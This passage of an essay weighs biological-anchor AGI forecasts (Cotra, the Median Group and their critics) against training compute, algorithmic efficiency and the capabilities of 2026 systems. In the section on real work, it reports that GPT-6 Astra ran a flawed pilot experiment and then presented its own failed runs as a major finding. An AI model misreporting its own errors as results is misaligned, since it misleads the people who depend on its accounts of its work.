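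Both models can also be criticised for depending heavily on uncertain inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that her numbers for algorithmic progress were not very reliable either. According to Astral Codex Ten, the point about Moore's law was mistaken but the general worry was correct, since one badly estimated input was enough to spoil the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the forecast overconfident because Cotra used single values for uncertain trends. The Median Group's conclusion depends similarly on its difficulty multiplier, though this is easier to see because the model is smaller.

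### Byrnes and the lifetime anchor

Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. A network much smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from very short data points, or a large network might learn from far fewer examples than existing trends imply. She thought both unlikely. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes replies that those trends need not hold for an algorithm like the brain's.

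This is a fair reply, but it makes the date of AGI depend on when somebody discovers the algorithm, and a training compute figure of 10²⁴ FLOP does not help predict that.

Cotra also argued that companies could already have afforded a training run of this size. This argument is weak against Byrnes, because no company could have run an algorithm that nobody had found. It is stronger against the optimistic version of the Median Group's scenario, which uses existing methods. If real life had been as easy to learn as Go, a company could have trained one simulated person in 2019 for about $10 million, but none had done so. This is some evidence for a multiplier well above 1, although a company would also have needed a suitable training environment.

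### Evolution as an upper bound

If natural selection produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers should need no more than that. Cotra thinks they could do it with much less. Animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would require, and luck often determined which animals reproduced. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second, yet AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the first jellyfish.

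Critics object that the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only nervous systems. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the criticisms. Jennifer Lin points out that rerunning evolution would also require a complex environment, bodies to connect the brains to it, and a wide enough range of possible brains to search. Nuño Sempere's estimate for the environment ranges from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, however, would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

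Ege Erdil reached 10⁴⁵ by a different method. He assumed that all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun was used for computation at the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with more realistic efficiencies. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They consider even these results conservative, since most of the Sun's energy on Earth goes into processes that handle information less efficiently than a person does.

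The molecular figure is not a serious problem for the upper bound, for the same reason that a thinking machine need not simulate the brain's molecules. Another of Erdil's arguments is harder to answer. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they can't tell from the Earth's history whether evolution was lucky. A typical attempt might require up to a million times as much computation as evolution on Earth did. Hobbhahn, however, would reduce the evolution anchor's weight to 3 per cent, because evolution searches so inefficiently.

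Cotra put a 10 per cent chance on needing more compute than the evolution anchor, but thought 25 per cent would be defensible. The choice mostly affects the chance that nobody can afford transformative AI this century, and has much less effect on the earliest dates. It does not directly affect the Median Group's scenario, in which simulated people learn over lifetimes instead of evolving. The compute needed to simulate the environment matters much more in that scenario than in the evolution anchor. An environment that took 10²⁸ FLOP to simulate would be negligible next to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it would take ten times the training compute in the lowest-compute version of the worked example.

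## What the systems trained since then show about the estimates

Developers took a different route from the one the Median Group assessed. They first train a neural network on human writing and other data, then apply reinforcement learning. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a passage, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives solving science problems and writing code as examples of what reinforcement learning then teaches.

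Pretraining avoids a lot of trial and error because it supplies a correct answer at every word, while a reward may come only at the end of a long task. The people who wrote the text had already done most of the trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each. A network that picks moves at random will solve it about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. If imitating people has taught the network to pick the right move 80 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

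Human data also removes most of the need for a simulated world. Setting a mathematics problem or testing a program takes far less computation than simulating surroundings in which people could grow up and invent language. No one knows how much compute human data saves in total, because no one has trained a comparably general system without it.

Reinforcement learning still contributes a great deal. Kaplan's article includes figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text. Later reinforcement learning does not affect this loss. The table gives the figures for four OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. The loss figures are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article.

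| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 12 points below o3. The timing of recent progress also suggests that reinforcement learning raises scores. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress on its own index nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, roughly when developers began to invest heavily in reinforcement learning. Benchmarks disproportionately test mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers are easy to reward, so these scores may exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning on other kinds of work.

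### Training compute in 2026

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish added that people often guess too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Someone replied that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the models.

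A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year, as it did between 2012 and 2017, it would have reached a billion times AlphaGo Zero's by late 2026. Carey was right that the trend could not last.

The same run used as much compute as 100 lives of 30 years each at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is a tenth of what the worked example would require for 1,000 simulated people if real life were as easy to learn as Go, and a hundredth of the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor. Comparing the run directly with Cotra's figure is misleading, because her figures assume the algorithms of 2020 and a FLOP achieves more in 2026.

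### How fast algorithms have improved

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared small and large models that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

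exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A sixfold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 6⁵, or about 7,800, over five years. Earlier estimates were lower. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain. The last column of the table shows how much compute it would have taken to match a 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming steady improvement over the six years.

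| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over five years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3-fold | 240-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Ho and colleagues, average of three families | 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 only | 20-fold | 3.2 million-fold | 6 × 10³³ |

The lowest result is below the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the highest is above the median for her genome anchor. At the central rate, a 2026 run comes close to 10³¹ FLOP, her median for a brain-sized network with short horizons. This anchor arguably describes pretraining best, since the network gets feedback on every word. But the range is too wide to tell from training compute alone which of her anchors developers have passed.

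The sixfold yearly gain can't be assumed to apply to the Median Group's scenario. Part of the improvement in language models comes from better text and from better ways of training a network that has already read it, neither of which would help a system that learns from scratch in a simulated world. With a difficulty multiplier of 10³, the worked example required 10³⁰ FLOP in 2019. If the gains did transfer in full, five years of them would reduce that to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a large company could have afforded the project by about 2024. Reinforcement learning has also become more efficient. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the number of training examples that game-playing systems need halves every 5 to 20 months, which is an 8-fold to 4,000-fold reduction over five years. These figures count examples in games, however, so they are weak evidence about the compute needed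 to learn real life.

Even for language models, extrapolating the sixfold rate is risky. Ho and colleagues report a range of 1-fold to 50-fold a year, mostly because the three LLaMA families give different values of *k*, and the researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a high rate. They also assumed, without the data to test it, that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of compute. The sixfold rate can't continue for very long, because after 14 years a task that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10¹⁵, or one second of a brain's computation.

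Hardware has been more predictable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 a year, almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed.

### What the systems can and cannot do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

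Claude did this over months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance, according to a *Quanta Magazine* account cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But the same account describes 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

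Ordinary office work is harder to automate than these results suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. No model met the standard expected of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82 per cent of the grading criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

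In the previous round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an output that meets 65 per cent of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes.

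The tests somewhat understate what the models can do, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually got right first time. A broader measure is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. When it came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. That figure has since risen rapidly, to 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

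### Whether this counts as AGI

People who agree on all these results still disagree about whether AGI exists. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI" for a system that is superb at some tasks and poor at others. If AGI has to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, the failures at Epoch show that it has not arrived.

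The choice of definition matters most for the simple lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. On Brockman's view, AGI took perhaps a hundred times that much compute, so this crude estimate was within about two orders of magnitude. On the stricter view, a hundred times the estimate has not been enough, and nobody knows how much more compute AGI will take. Neither view implies that a network learns as efficiently as a brain, since the text used in pretraining records the work of many people.

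Cotra's forecast depends less on how AGI is defined because her target was AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet that target, and AI has not met it yet, so her median of 2052 could still be right by her original definition. That date looks much too late if systems like today's can soon automate AI research.

The definition of AGI makes little difference to the Median Group's conclusion, which concerned a particular way of training a system. None of the systems now called AGI learned that way. No one has succeeded with the group's scenario in seven years, which is consistent with the conclusion but is fairly weak evidence for it, because developers had a cheaper alternative and little reason to try. Their choice to begin with human text is more informative, because they made it despite having billions of dollars to spend and plenty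 of experience with reinforcement learning.

The success of language models doesn't support the report's scenario or reveal the size of its difficulty multiplier, because the multiplier describes learning real life by trial and error, and pretraining skips much of that. On a loose reading of the report's title, deep RL has still turned out to be a credible route, since today's models are deep neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning.

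The recent systems make it harder to conclude from the report that AGI by any route is far away. Taylor doubted, on other grounds, that AI would entirely automate programming within 30 years, and that doubt now seems much less likely to be right.

### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's computing speed to predict AGI in the late 2020s, when few of their contemporaries expected it so soon. But those dates have not passed, so the record is good only if AGI arrives in the next few years. A later model by Tom Davidson, which took its compute requirement from biological anchors, originally predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

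The AI Futures Project's model nevertheless sets its compute requirement without reference to the brain. Like Cotra's model, it projects "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It estimates how much is needed by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Its first milestone is an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then estimates how much such an AI would speed up further research. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than extra compute does.

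This replaces a guess about biology with measurements of real systems, but forecasters still have to guess how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was unsure whether a month was enough or whether the answer was closer to a hundred years. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo preferred a trend in which each doubling of task length comes faster than the last. Switching to a constant doubling time delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034, while using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the measurements are also getting harder to make.

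In 2026 the project added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and full automation at an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028. If the uplift were only 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, it would take about 44 months. An error of a factor of 25 in the starting value therefore shifts the date by less than two years. A similar error in the difficulty multiplier would have put the Median Group's scenario out of reach even for a government.
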